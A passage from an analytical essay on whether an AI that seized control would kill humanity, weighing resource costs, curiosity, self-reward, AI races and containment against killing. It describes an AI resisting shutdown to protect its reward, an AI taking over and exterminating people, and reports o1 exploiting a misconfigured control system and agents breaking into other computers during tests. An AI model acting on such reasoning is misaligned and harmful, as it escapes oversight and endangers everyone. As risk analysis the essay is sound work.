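Schmidhuber also argues that AIs would go where the resources are. TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) quotes him telling a United Nations conference that year that most resources "are not in our thin film of biosphere but out there in space". The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light. He expected AIs to travel as radio signals and to cover the galaxy within a few hundred thousand years. In an interview later that year, quoted in Axios' *computers to be smarter than man by 2050 says ai expert* (2017), he said this would take a couple of million years. Kornetzke similarly suggests that a superintelligence could simply leave.

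Soares replies that the AI doesn't have to choose between the Sun and the living things on Earth, because "it can just harvest both". An AI that gives people no weight would collect any resource that yields more than collecting it uses up, even if another resource is far bigger. Similarly, a mining company with an enormous deposit in one valley will still dig up a small one in the next valley if that is profitable. By Soares's rough figure, quoted from memory, burning a patch of living matter yields about ten times as much energy as a day's sunlight on the same patch. The AI could make this small gain only once, but any net gain is enough for a completely indifferent AI.

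The Sun matters more, because life on Earth depends on it. Soares expects an advanced AI to surround it with a Dyson sphere, a vast array of collectors that captures most of a star's light, or to take the Sun apart. Either would freeze the Earth, even if the AI never touched anything on its surface. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky likewise denies that the Sun's size guarantees that the Earth would keep its small share. It is therefore only partly reassuring that most of the energy is in space, since the AI has little need of people's land but a strong reason to take their sunlight.

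An AI could also fill the galaxy and still keep every factory it had on Earth. Schmidhuber says that AIs will "emigrate", but the word is misleading, because a program that sends itself to another star by radio sends a copy, and the original can keep running on Earth.

The AI would probably also start on Earth, because the mines, power stations and chip factories it controls right after a takeover are all here, and it would need them to build the first machines that could work anywhere else. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who replied to Soares's post, thinks that climate damage from this rapid industrialisation is a much more plausible danger than a Dyson sphere. He also suggests that an AI might be too impatient to delay colonising space. Such an AI could be more dangerous than one with no interest in space, because it would be in a hurry to use whatever was nearest. Soares points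 out that the expansion of the universe keeps putting more galaxies out of reach, so an AI that starts a little earlier can get to a few more of them.

Soares says repeatedly that his post is only about an AI that is completely indifferent to people. The resources available in space wouldn't lead that AI to spare anyone. But they matter a great deal for an AI that cares about people even slightly, because the more it can get elsewhere, the smaller the share of its resources it gives up by sparing the Earth.

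### Curiosity about people

When Elon Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side, because a universe with people in it is more interesting than one without them. This is a better argument than saying an AI would ignore people, since it gives the AI a reason to keep them alive even when they are in its way.

Musk has sometimes been less confident that machines would enjoy human company. Genetic Literacy Project's *Viewpoint* (2024) quotes him as saying that a computer talking to people would get impatient, because it would be "like talking to a tree". The two remarks are compatible, since botanists find trees interesting without talking to them. But botanists also cut up the plants they study, so an AI's interest in people would not necessarily keep them safe.

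Schmidhuber agrees that AIs would be curious about people, but he expects that curiosity to fade. He has worked for decades on what he calls artificial curiosity, which means building agents that devise their own experiments to learn new things about the world. In the Hindu interview he says AIs will be "super interested in us" as long as they don't understand life and civilisation. After that, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast, they will lose interest, as people do in things they understand, and turn to others of their own kind. According to Teslarati, he has talked to Musk for hours to try to calm his fears about AI, but on Schmidhuber's account people could rely on an AI's curiosity only until it understood them, which a superintelligence might do quickly. In Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training by reward), similarly calls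 humans the most interesting part of the universe now but can imagine a time when they no longer are.

*Taking the AI's Perspective*, in the book's supplement, describes a sharper objection that Yudkowsky put to Schmidhuber at a conference in 2009. Schmidhuber wanted to give superintelligent AIs one overriding goal, to find simple explanations for everything they observed. He thought such an AI would value humans as producers of science and art, because science consists largely of simple explanations and people often find simple, symmetrical things beautiful. Yudkowsky pointed out an easier way to reach the goal. A random-number generator turns a short starting number, called a seed, into a long string of digits that looks like noise. The AI could build huge numbers of devices that show it such strings and then reveal the seeds. Each time, a complicated observation would turn out to have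 a very simple explanation. The AI could do this thousands or millions of times more often than it could learn anything from a conversation with a human.

This seems a decisive objection to the goal as Schmidhuber stated it. It's less damaging to Musk's version, because an AI that wants to understand the universe would learn nothing about it from its own random-number generators. Other objections apply to Musk's version. *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, also from the supplement, argues that even if people interested an AI, it could use their matter and energy to build minds that interested it more. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* extends this argument to almost every purpose, because free and healthy people are hardly ever the most efficient means to anything. And if the AI wanted a record of humanity, it could preserve people's brains or store a digital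 file of how their atoms were arranged.

By Greenblatt's definitions, an AI that kept humans only as files would have caused extinction. One that kept a few thousand people alive to study would have caused mass death, and it might treat the survivors like laboratory mice. An AI's curiosity is therefore a better reason to doubt extinction than to expect a tolerable future.

One argument in Musk's favor is that people and their societies are very complicated, and an AI might not know in advance what it would later want to learn from them. If it recorded people and then killed them, its records might lack something it needed. Keeping people alive would be a sensible precaution, even for an AI that felt no curiosity and only calculated how useful new information might be. One commenter on Soares's post objects that he left out people's value for science. But the precaution is worth less as the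 AI gets better at scanning and simulation, and it might require fewer people than are alive now.

A clever AI would not necessarily be curious, either. Humans investigate odd things partly because they enjoy it. Someone might dig at a discoloured patch of soil on a whim and find buried treasure. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* argues that an AI could get the same benefit without the enjoyment, by using past cases to estimate how often idle digging is worthwhile. Curiosity about people would therefore have to come from training. If developers could reliably make an AI find living, free people interesting, they could probably make it care about people directly, which would be a better use of the skill.

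The same supplement warns that people tend to look for solutions they would like and then expect a non-human process to find them. In its example, from the late 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade and colleagues bred beetles under conditions that favoured groups with slow population growth. The beetles laid fewer eggs, took longer to grow up, or became cannibals that preferred larvae, rather than eating modestly and leaving food for others, as people might have hoped. The warning is useful, but selection in beetles is a poor model of AI training in one important respect. Developers train today's systems largely on human writing and human approval, which gives them at least some push towards things people like. How far that push would go in a superintelligence is a separate dispute.

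### Changing its own reward

An AI might also lose interest in the world. *Why AI is unlikely to take over the world*, a 2015 blog post, describes an AI that collects stamps. Its utility function scores each plan by the number of stamps it would bring. Conquering the planet would earn a large but finite score. If the AI can edit its own code, it can instead make the function return infinity, with far less effort. Forbidding the edit wouldn't help, since the AI could edit the prohibition too. Once the function returned infinity, all actions would score equally, and an AI that broke ties by choosing the least effort would sit silently "in a state of infinite bliss".

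The post compares this to a job where you have to make the number on a screen as high as possible. You could press the buttons provided, but it would be easier to open the machine and set the number yourself. That makes sense if you want the number itself, but a stamp-collecting AI wants stamps. It would judge the plan of rewriting its utility function by the function it has now, and see that the plan would leave it with hardly any stamps. *Curiosity Isn't Convergent* makes the same point with an AI that wants to fill the universe with titanium cubes. Even though the AI can predict that a changed version of itself would be happier and never want to change back, it refuses the change because there would be fewer cubes. Similarly, you would probably refuse a pill that made you care only about titanium cubes, even though you would be delighted with it afterwards. For this reason, Omohundro expected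 goal-seeking systems to protect themselves against counterfeit utility.

Some AIs might want the reward number itself, since developers train many systems by giving them numerical rewards. Such an AI could set its own reward to the maximum and then have nothing to gain from paper clips or galaxies. But it might still want to stay on for as many years as possible, getting the maximum each year. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance each year that people switch it off, it can expect about 1,000 years of reward. Reducing that chance to one in a million would raise the total to about a million years. Almost everything it could still gain would come from making itself safer, and people would be one of the dangers.

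The 2015 post avoids this result by making the reward infinite. A thousand years of infinite reward is no more than one second of it, so the AI has no reason to protect its future reward. That works only if the AI is indifferent to how long the reward lasts, and nobody can be sure that a trained system would be. The post's evidence is that people take drugs to trigger the brain's reward system directly, but some people with an addiction also steal to pay for the next dose. According to *Is This the Singularity?*, the agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to get better test scores, and they entered another company's computers to do it. This is only one incident, but it shows that a system seeking only a score can still do harm outside its own machine.

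Self-reward is also a problematic argument about what happens after a takeover, because an AI that could satisfy itself by editing a number, and didn't care how long that lasted, would have had no reason to take over. If a self-rewarding AI were in control, that would suggest it had taken over to protect its reward. It would need few resources, but it would have a reason to make sure nobody could ever interfere.

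### Machines without emotions

In *AI Can Destroy Humanity. But Why Would It?*, the sociologist Ellis Cashmore (2026) thinks people imagine AI rising against them because they attribute to it "human emotions and drives" that machines don't have. Conquerors act out of fear or a desire for glory or revenge, and a computer program needs none of these.

He is right that nobody should expect hatred by default. People evolved anger and the urge to dominate through a long history of competing with each other, which AI systems don't share. But this doesn't refute the argument that an AI would kill everyone, because the people who make that argument agree with him on this point. Soares's post quotes Yudkowsky's well-known line that the AI "does not hate you, nor does it love you", then explains why it would kill you anyway.

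The chess program Stockfish beats the best human players without feeling excitement at winning or hostility toward its opponents, so emotion isn't needed to win. An AI without emotions would also feel no pity for people and no guilt about what it did to them. Pity and guilt have sometimes led human conquerors to spare the defeated. Lacking emotions would therefore remove some motives for killing and some for holding back, and it's hard to say which effect matters more without knowing more about the AI's goals.

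Cashmore accepts that machines without feelings could still be harmful. He points out that in Darwin's theory a living thing can survive without consciously wanting to, and says that an AI that modified its own code to compete for resources could develop a tendency to preserve itself. An AI might also come to hate people. Developers train language models on human writing, which contains plenty of resentment, and Christiano lists the possibility that AIs "may just not like humans very much" among the ways people could die. But that dislike would be an accident of training, and a similar accident might lead an AI to like people.

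### An AI that would leave people alone

An AI that didn't want to expand could safely ignore people. If it wanted, for example, a virtual universe of modest size or a reward it didn't mind losing, it would have no use for people's land or sunlight. But an AI like that is unlikely to have taken over the world, except to protect itself.

If several AIs shared control, people would not be safe just because one of them lost interest in the Earth, since the others could use whatever it left. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber himself expects people to give AIs many different goals, often partly in conflict with human ones, and expects physical resources to determine which AIs multiply and become dominant. AIs that withdrew into their own pleasure would not multiply, so the ones that wanted more would end up with most of the resources. This is hard to reconcile with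 his assurance that people will be as safe as frogs.

The other kind of AI that would leave people alive is one that wants them alive. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers collapsed after the invention of the car. The ones that remain are there mostly because some people like having them around. A horse doesn't have to be the most efficient use of its field, as long as the owner likes it more than whatever else could go there. An AI's curiosity could keep people alive in the same way if it were about living people and a recording would not satisfy it. How strongly the AI would have to want people around depends on what it would give up by leaving them the space they need.

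## What would it cost an AI to leave people alive?

After a takeover, people could die without the AI attacking them. They need breathable air, crops and a narrow range of temperatures, which machines don't need. In the Redwood Research notes, Greenblatt thinks that industrial expansion (the rapid growth of AI-run mines, factories and power plants) would kill everyone by default, but that the AI would have to give up very little to prevent this. Rough physics calculations are enough to check much of this.

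### How industry could kill people by accident

Almost all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. Human civilisation uses about 20 terawatts (a terawatt is a trillion watts), while the Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, so our waste heat makes little difference to the climate. If AI-run industry doubled this energy use every year, with power from fusion reactors or from sunlight collected in space, its waste heat after ten years would equal about a sixth of the sunlight the Earth absorbs. The planet would warm by about 11 °C before it gave off as much heat as it received. After fourteen years, the surface would be warming towards an average temperature above the boiling point of water. This calculation ignores feedbacks that would add to the warming, such as extra water vapour trapping more heat. The deep oceans would take decades to warm fully, but crops would fail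 long before that.

Factories could ruin the air too. An AI that didn't care about people would have no reason to filter dust and poisonous gases out of its factories' exhaust, unless these damaged its machines. It might also prefer an atmosphere with less oxygen, because oxygen corrodes metal.

The AI could also clear forests and farmland to build on the land or burn the plants for energy. All the living matter on Earth holds very roughly 2 × 10²² joules, enough to run present-day civilisation for about thirty years. The Sun gives off the same amount in about a twenty-thousandth of a second. So living things would be most useful as fuel early on, before the AI had large solar collectors in space.

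An AI that left people alive would have to leave them enough sunlight. *On eating the sun*, an essay about why an expanding civilisation would want the Sun, says the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light-years of Earth. It cites the physicist Seth Lloyd's calculation that the maximum number of operations a computer can do each second is proportional to its energy, nearly all of which is in its mass. An AI that wanted as much computing as possible might therefore want the Sun as raw material as well as for its light. If it dismantled the Sun, the Earth would freeze. If it only surrounded the Sun with collectors and let the used energy escape as infrared light, the Earth might stay fairly warm, but plants can't grow on that light.

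Taking the Earth apart would probably come last. Pulling its matter apart against gravity takes about 2.5 × 10³² joules, which is roughly a week of the Sun's output, or 45 million years of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. An AI would need most of a Dyson sphere to do this in any reasonable time. Heat and pollution would threaten people much earlier, so an AI that wanted to keep them alive would have to start using resources to protect them when it had the fewest.

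### The price of sunlight, food and time

Seen from the Sun, the Earth is a disc with a radius of 6,371 kilometres at a distance of about 150 million kilometres. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so the Earth's share of its light is the area of that disc divided by the area of a sphere with the radius of the Earth's orbit:

πr² / 4πd² = (r / 2d)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, Yudkowsky says that an AI with a Dyson sphere would give up 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's energy by leaving a hole that lets daylight reach Earth.

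People themselves need far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion people need 800 billion watts (0.8 terawatts) of food energy. That is about 2 parts in a million billion of the Sun's output, which is about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts. Crops turn only about 1% of the light they receive into food, so growing all the food under lamps would take about 80 terawatts. If the AI also gave people the 20 terawatts they use now, for heating, air, water and everything else, the total would be 100 terawatts, or about 3 parts in 10 trillion of the Sun's output.

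An AI that wants to settle other galaxies also loses something by waiting, because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. The philosopher Toby Ord worked out how fast this happens. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, finds that the reachable region loses about one part in 5 billion of its volume each year, or about three galaxies. A month's delay therefore costs:

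1/12 × 1/5,000,000,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹

This is one part in 60 billion. The proportion is nearly the same for spacecraft travelling at 2% of the speed of light or faster, but it depends on the standard model of cosmology, in which the expansion of the universe keeps accelerating. Stars also burn fuel during the delay that the AI could have used, but for a star like the Sun that yearly loss is only about a twentieth as large.

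| What the AI gives up | Share lost | Share of what |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 1 in 2.2 billion | The Sun's output |
| Power to shelter and feed 8 billion people indoors | 1 in 4 trillion | The Sun's output |
| Food energy alone | 1 in 500 trillion | The Sun's output |
| A year's delay | 1 in 5 billion | Reachable galaxies |
| A month's delay | 1 in 60 billion | Reachable galaxies |
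| A day's delay | 1 in 1.8 trillion | Reachable galaxies |

An AI that will never leave the Solar System would lose more by keeping Earth sunlit than from a month's delay. If an AI wants billions of galaxies, however, one star's light is almost nothing, and nearly all of what it would lose by sparing people comes from the delay. Greenblatt also says that the slowdown is probably the AI's main loss from keeping people alive.

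### How long the delay would be

Christiano, in his reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*, guesses that an AI could get between a trillionth and a billionth more resources by killing people. He thinks keeping the Earth livable would delay the AI by closer to a month than a year. On the views of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which expects much faster progress, he thinks the delay should be hours or days. Greenblatt thinks it would probably be under a month and very likely under a year. On Ord's figures, a delay of two days to a year would lose the AI a share of resources within Christiano's range.

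These delays are guesses, but there is good reason to expect them to be short. When industry keeps doubling, even a large loss at the start costs little time. If the AI's factories doubled in number every month and it gave up half of them at the outset, it would be one doubling, or one month, behind. Giving up a tenth would put it about five days behind.

The AI could also move its heavy industry off the Earth. Suppose it stopped expanding here when it used 100 times as much energy as humanity does now, which would add about 1 °C of warming through waste heat. Lifting a million tonnes of machinery clear of the Earth's gravity would, in theory, take as much energy as the AI used in about half a minute. Even if it wasted 99% of the energy, the lift would use less than an hour's supply. The machinery could then multiply in space, where its heat would do people no harm. The AI's expansion would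 be delayed longer if factories turned out to be much harder to build in space than on Earth.

Greenblatt separates three ways of keeping people alive:

- Preserving the Earth, with its climate and living things more or less intact, would be the most expensive. He thinks it would probably cost less than a billionth of the AI's long-run resources.
- Sheltering people while industry wrecked the planet around them would cost less.
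- Keeping people only as uploads (digitised brains) might cost about a trillionth, or even less. Uploads need no air or crops, and the AI could store the scans and run them later.

By Ord's figures, a billionth corresponds to a five-year delay and a trillionth to a delay of less than two days. So Greenblatt's estimate of the delay could be much too low, and preserving the Earth would still fall within his limit.

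The differences between the three options matter more to people than to the AI. An AI with a faint wish to keep humans alive would have a reason to choose whichever option satisfied that wish with the fewest resources. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made this point, writing that uploads look much more efficient than saving the physical Earth. By Greenblatt's definition, people uploaded against their will could count as dead. So even if keeping humans alive took few resources, billions of people could still die, depending on what exactly the AI wants to keep.

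### When would an AI pay?

Let *w* be the weight the AI gives people's survival, measured as the largest share of its goal that it would give up to keep them alive. Let *c* be the share it would actually lose by doing so in the cheapest way that counts. The decision rule is then:

The AI spares people if *w* > *c*.

If *c* is one in 60 billion and *w* is one in a billion, the AI keeps people alive, and would even if *c* were fifteen times higher. If *w* is one in a trillion, it won't accept a month's delay, though it might keep people as uploads. If *w* is zero, it won't accept any loss.

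An AI could give human lives a weight that sounds generous and still be unwilling to delay its expansion for long to spare them. One reader of the Redwood Research notes imagined an AI that loses 1 unit for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units from each star it uses. Killing all 8 billion people would then be as bad as losing 8 million stars, and the reader expected this AI to slow its expansion to avoid it. But if a galaxy has 100 billion stars, Ord's figure of three galaxies lost per year of delay comes to about 9,500 stars a second, so the AI would wait only about 14 minutes. It would leave people the whole Solar System, which has only one star, as long as this didn't slow it down.

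An AI that gives up a share of its resources may also lose a larger or smaller share of its goal. The theorem-proving AI has diminishing returns, so it would lose even less than these figures suggest. But an AI that specifically wants to turn the Earth into a giant data centre, one of Christiano's examples, could lose nearly all of its goal by leaving the Earth alone, however many galaxies it could have instead.

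Greenblatt also allows that an AI might care enough and still never get around to acting on it. People and organisations are bad at pursuing very small aims that need few resources and have nothing to do with their main work, because organising the effort is more trouble than the aim seems to be worth. A sceptic might add that an AI would have to take people into account in every plan, and that this thinking could use more resources than the sunlight they need. That seems unlikely for an AI with a whole star. A trillionth of the Sun's output is about 380 terawatts, nearly twenty times what human civilisation uses now, so even that tiny share could support a large department with no other job. The objection is stronger in the first months, when the AI would have little energy to spare and the damage would already be starting.

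### Impatience

The prices so far assume that the AI cares as much about a paper clip made in a billion years as about one made today. Economists describe an agent that prefers earlier results as having a discount rate. At a rate of 10% a year, something a year away is worth 1/1.1 as much as the same thing now, and a month's delay costs:

1 − 1.1^(−1/12) ≈ 0.8%

That is nearly half a billion times the loss from galaxies receding out of reach in a month. Even at 1% a year, a month's delay means a loss of about 0.08%. At roughly a thousandth of a percent a year, the loss is about one in a million, still tens of thousands of times the loss from receding galaxies. The tiny figures that Christiano and Greenblatt give therefore apply only to an AI with almost perfect patience.

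An AI that discounts the future also cares less about the distant universe. At a discount rate of 10% a year, it values a paper clip 73 years from now about a thousandth as much as one today, and galaxies millions of light-years away are worth almost nothing to it. Most of what it can use soon is on or near the Earth, so the resources taken up by people and farmland would be a much larger share of everything it values.

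A patient AI might still act as if it were impatient. Suppose it believes that, while it is confined to the Earth, it has a one-in-10,000 chance each year of being destroyed by an accident. An extra month of confinement would then reduce the resources it can expect to gain by about one part in 120,000, hundreds of thousands of times more than it would lose from galaxies receding out of reach during that month. But it could greatly reduce this risk by sending a few copies of itself into space early, while still keeping the Earth livable.

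Greenblatt points out that impatience also makes a takeover less likely. Planning and winning one takes time, and an AI that badly wants results now may prefer a deal with people to a larger gain later. AIs that take over should therefore be more patient than AIs in general, but one could still be patient enough to spend a year taking over and too impatient to accept another month's delay to keep people alive.

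### Races between AIs

Christiano thinks conflict between powerful AI systems is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. A system that slows down alone may lose a great deal to the others, even though they would all lose hardly anything by slowing down together.

Suppose two AIs each control half of the world's industry, and each doubles its factories, mines and power plants every month by building new ones. One of them stops building for a month to protect people. Its rival is now twice its size, and if both then grow at the same rate, the AI that stopped ends up with a third of the world's industry instead of half, which is a third less than it would have had. If it stopped for only a day, it would end up with a little over 1% less. But if the larger AI could use its advantage to destroy the smaller one, the AI that stopped might lose everything, even after a short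 pause.

An AI that stopped building might not save anyone, because its rival's waste heat would warm the same planet. An AI that cared slightly about people would then have reason to keep building, since it would lose a lot by stopping and people might die anyway.

Both AIs would do better if they agreed to slow down by a month, since each would lose only one part in 60 billion of the reachable galaxies. If the rival didn't care about people at all, the AI that did could compensate it with slightly more than the share it lost. They would have trouble trusting each other, because each could gain a lot by secretly building during the pause. Greenblatt therefore treats a race as dangerous only if the AIs can't coordinate and protecting people would use up a large share of what any one of them stands to gain.

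Soares replied to Christiano that he doesn't expect long fights over resources, because he thinks a single AI could easily gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, that AI would soon have no rivals to fall behind, and people's survival would depend on what it wants. Good coordination among several AIs wouldn't save people by itself, because, as a commenter on *But why would the AI kill us?* observes, the AIs could agree to divide the universe and leave humanity out of the negotiations.

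### Yudkowsky's reply about the billionaire

In his 2024 essay, Yudkowsky disputes a claim popular among effective accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible. They say that superintelligences will leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so large. He compares this to expecting money from Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, who then had about $170 billion. The Earth receives about the same fraction of the Sun's light as $77.18 is of that fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he won't, because he has no reason to. Yudkowsky says that whether Arnault would send it depends almost entirely on whether he wants to.

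Several commenters objected to the example because Arnault has given about $100 million to charity, so anyone who predicted that he would spare a little for the less fortunate would have been right. They also objected that people wouldn't be asking an AI for a gift, only to keep the planet they already live on. Yudkowsky answers the first objection by saying that even if Arnault spent all his money on random things at $77 each, he would pay for fewer than three billion of them, and any particular one would probably not be among them.

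But an AI that takes over the Earth has to decide what happens to the people on it, as one commenter points out, whereas Arnault can go his whole life without thinking about you. This makes it more likely that the AI would have some preference about people, though that doesn't help them if the AI considers them and gives them no weight.

Yudkowsky also has to explain why an AI would bother to take the last few billionths of the Sun's light. Part of his answer is that if a company built an AI that escaped into the woods with one solar panel and left everyone alone, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He adds that training on hard problems teaches persistence. In a 2024 security test, for example, OpenAI's model o1 had to break into a program that had failed to start. It found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the program and had the copy print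 the answer.

But pursuing a goal persistently is different from wanting as much as possible. A commenter says AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, often led by one or two points near the end of a game, then played careless moves and won by half a point. Its developers had trained it to win by any margin. Programs that aim for the largest margin reportedly play much more ruthlessly. An AI that only wanted to be sure of some limited result might likewise leave the Earth its sunlight because it had no use for the extra energy.

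Yudkowsky argues that an AI content with a limited result might still build a successor that wants more, if that were an easy way to get the result. He also thinks that if training gives an AI a hundred different wants, at least one will probably be a want that more energy can always satisfy a little better. Neither argument proves that an AI would use all the sunlight, but an AI that has already taken over the world is more likely than most to have such a want.

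If such an AI gives people no weight, the size of the Solar System doesn't change whether it would leave them alive. The figures in the table show how weak a motive to spare people could be enough for a patient AI with no rivals, but not whether the AI would have one. That motive could come from its training or from someone who could reward it.

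## Would killing everyone be cheaper than keeping people powerless?

An AI might have a reason to kill people even if they used none of its resources. People who have built one superintelligence know how to build another, and the new one could have different goals. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares grants that people alone might stand no chance against a superintelligence. But a rival superintelligence could threaten it, so he thinks an indifferent AI would get rid of people before they built one.

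This strengthens the interference argument by explaining how people could still be dangerous after they had lost their armies and power stations.

Soares considers two ways the AI could stay safe and leave people alive. It could make everything it owns robust enough to withstand any superintelligence people might build later. Or it could watch people so closely that it caught every attempt to build one, even while they looked for ways to evade it. He thinks killing people would be easier than either, and asks why an AI would "leave clever antagonists" at its rear.

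### What it would take to guard people

The commenter who proposed several superintelligent guards for each person was answering this kind of worry. The guards could also run the place where people lived. The AI would not need to invent anything, because it could copy the secure robots and software it already used everywhere else.

Suppose each person had five guards, and each guard used 100 watts, about as much as a human body. Guarding 8 billion people would then take 4 terawatts, or one part in 95 trillion of the Sun's output. If each guard needed 10 kilowatts, roughly as much as ten of today's most powerful AI chips, the total would be 400 terawatts, still only about a trillionth of the Sun's output.

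But an AI that has only just taken over would have only the power stations that people built, which supply about 3.5 terawatts of electricity on average. Running even the low-power guards for everyone would take more than that. So the commenter is probably right about an AI with industry across the Solar System, but not about one that has just taken over.

It might not need them, though. To build a rival, people would need huge numbers of specialised chips, which only a few factories can make. An AI that controlled those factories could stop supplying people. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that these chips last about five to seven years, so most of the chips people still had would wear out within a decade. People might hide some unused, or discover how to build a superintelligence with much less hardware. Even so, the AI could search for data centres and power lines much more easily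 than it could monitor what eight billion people were thinking. Taking away people's chips may therefore be easier than either killing everyone or monitoring everyone, the two options Soares compares.

The risk that people will build a rival superintelligence is also a better reason to destroy their industry than to kill everyone. The inhabitants of a remote fishing village can't build a superintelligence, so killing them would barely make the AI safer. Destroying the world's industry could still cause billions of deaths, because most people depend on it for food. Soares could reply that an AI planning for millions of years would have to keep watching the villagers' descendants if it spared the villagers, but wouldn't have to if it killed them. That is true, but one satellite might be enough to do the watching.

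### Comparing the two options

An AI choosing between containment and killing can compare its expected loss from each:

expected loss = *c* + *p* × *h*

Here *c* is the share of its goal that the AI gives up by carrying out the option, *p* is the chance that people still manage to interfere, and *h* is the share of its goal that the AI loses if they do. Interfering includes fighting off an attempt to kill them. An AI that places no value on people chooses the option with the smaller expected loss.

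We can compare two hypothetical AIs, one weak and one strong. The weak AI has just taken over. Its robots can keep the power stations and chip factories running without human help, but it has few robots to spare and can't see much of what people are doing. The strong AI has had decades to build and has industry throughout the Solar System. For both, we assume that interference would ruin everything, so *h* is 1.

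For the strong AI keeping people powerless, the table uses limits suggested by Christiano. He wrote that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to keep the chance of people seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion. The other numbers are invented, and the table leaves out the delay to the AI's expansion.

| | Cost of the option | Chance of interference | Expected loss |
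|---|---|---|---|
| Weak AI contains people | 2% | 10% | 12% |
| Weak AI kills people | 4% | 3% | 7% |
| Strong AI contains people | 1 in a trillion | 1 in a billion | About 1 in a billion |
| Strong AI kills people | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 100 million |

The weak AI does better by killing people, because it can't guard them reliably. It would kill them even if it cared about them slightly, since it would choose containment only if it valued their survival at more than 5% of its goal.

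The strong AI does better by containing people, but only under the table's assumption that people facing death would be more dangerous than people living in comfort. If its attempt to kill them had only a one-in-10-billion chance of going wrong, it would prefer to kill them. But even if killing them used no resources and carried no risk, the AI would gain only about a billionth of its goal, so a preference for living people slightly stronger than that would be enough to save them.

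A loss of a billionth is still about 60 times what the AI would lose from a month's delay in reaching other galaxies. The danger from people would therefore give it a stronger reason to kill them than the delay would, unless it made interference much less likely than one in a billion. It could probably do that by adding guards. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an essay on how people might survive without power, likewise argues that an AI with a large enough advantage could keep humanity safely alive using few of its resources. It adds that this matters only if the AI has some concern for people's interests.

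A weak AI could also contain people only until it became strong. The 10% risk in the table would then apply to a short period, perhaps a year or two if the AI's industry kept doubling every month. People who had just lost their chip factories might find it very hard to build a superintelligence that quickly. If the risk over that period were 4% instead of 10%, containment would have an expected loss of 6%, and even the weak AI would choose containment.

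### Killing during the takeover

An AI is likely to be weakest while it is still taking over. Christiano thinks killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to win a conflict with them. It might also threaten to kill many people to make the rest back down, and then carry out some of those threats. Or killing people might be the only reliable way it can find to stop them being dangerous. He thinks a very powerful AI would gain almost nothing by killing them.

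Threats work only if there are people left to give in. *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply to the RAND researchers by the Dutch campaign group Existential Risk Observatory, gives the example of Rotterdam. In May 1940, German bombing killed about 1,150 people there, roughly one in 8,000 of the Netherlands' 9 million or so inhabitants, and the country surrendered.

The Observatory uses this to show that an AI could win control without killing many people. It also shows why an AI that killed only to win might stop early. But control can make later killing easier. After the surrender, the German occupiers and their collaborators deported the country's Jews, and about three-quarters of them were dead by the end of the war. They had posed no military threat to the occupiers, who killed them for ideological reasons.

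Christiano thinks the most likely cause of human extinction after a takeover is conflict between powerful AIs. Such a conflict would bring back some of the dangers of the takeover itself. An AI at war might seize farms and power stations that people needed, because a few days' advantage could decide the outcome. Guarding people would also take robots away from the fighting, and it would be less reliable, since an enemy could free the prisoners or give them weapons. An AI that was overwhelmingly stronger than people could therefore still prefer to kill them, as the weak AI in the table does, if it had a rival as strong as itself.

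One commenter on Soares's post thinks that competing AIs would probably cooperate to take power from humans, since European colonial powers conquered other peoples while constantly fighting each other. The commenter expects the AIs to eventually settle their own conflict by negotiation. That would remove the military reason for killing people, but people would still have no power.

### Would people fight back?

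John Clark Levin, responding to Greenblatt's notes on fatalities, expects an AI takeover to end with either relatively few deaths or human extinction. He doubts that people would stand by while AI-run industry killed them. He thinks that if they could see that the oceans were going to boil, they would fight desperately. Either they would defeat the AI before it had a decisive advantage, or it would exterminate them to end the threat.

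Levin also argues that defences tend to fail suddenly. Hospitals can keep deaths low during a pandemic until they have too many patients, and then many more people die. An army can protect civilians from a genocidal enemy until it loses, and then massacres may follow. He compares this to airliner accidents. Most kill nobody, but about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board, because only a narrow range of impacts kills some passengers but not others.

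But an airliner crash has no purpose, whereas an AI that killed people to end their resistance could stop when they surrendered. Wars often have death tolls between almost none and everyone, as when Poland lost about a sixth of its population in the Second World War. Levin could reply that a superintelligence would have a far greater advantage than any human army. But that advantage would make it easier to disarm everyone as well as to kill them.

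Levin thinks an AI is unlikely to disarm people and then let its industry kill billions of them, because it would have to care enough about human life to take power without killing, but not enough to protect people afterwards. Yet an AI with no concern for human life might disarm people because that was easier than fighting them. Its industry could then kill everyone, which would fit Levin's conclusion but not his reason for it. Another AI might care enough to shelter a few thousand people and let the rest die. Levin puts survivors held in something like a zoo in the same category as extinction, so some outcomes that fit his prediction would leave a few people alive.

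In his response, he also questions whether the AI would calculate its losses at all. When today's AI systems defy people, he says, they have usually hallucinated or slipped into a deranged or malicious persona. A more powerful system might decide to kill everyone even at great risk to itself, for example after a physics experiment upset its whole understanding of the world. That is a good reason not to rely too much on formulas like the one above. But an AI that irrational would be less likely to win a long conflict or run an economy afterwards.

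### How hard it would be to kill everyone

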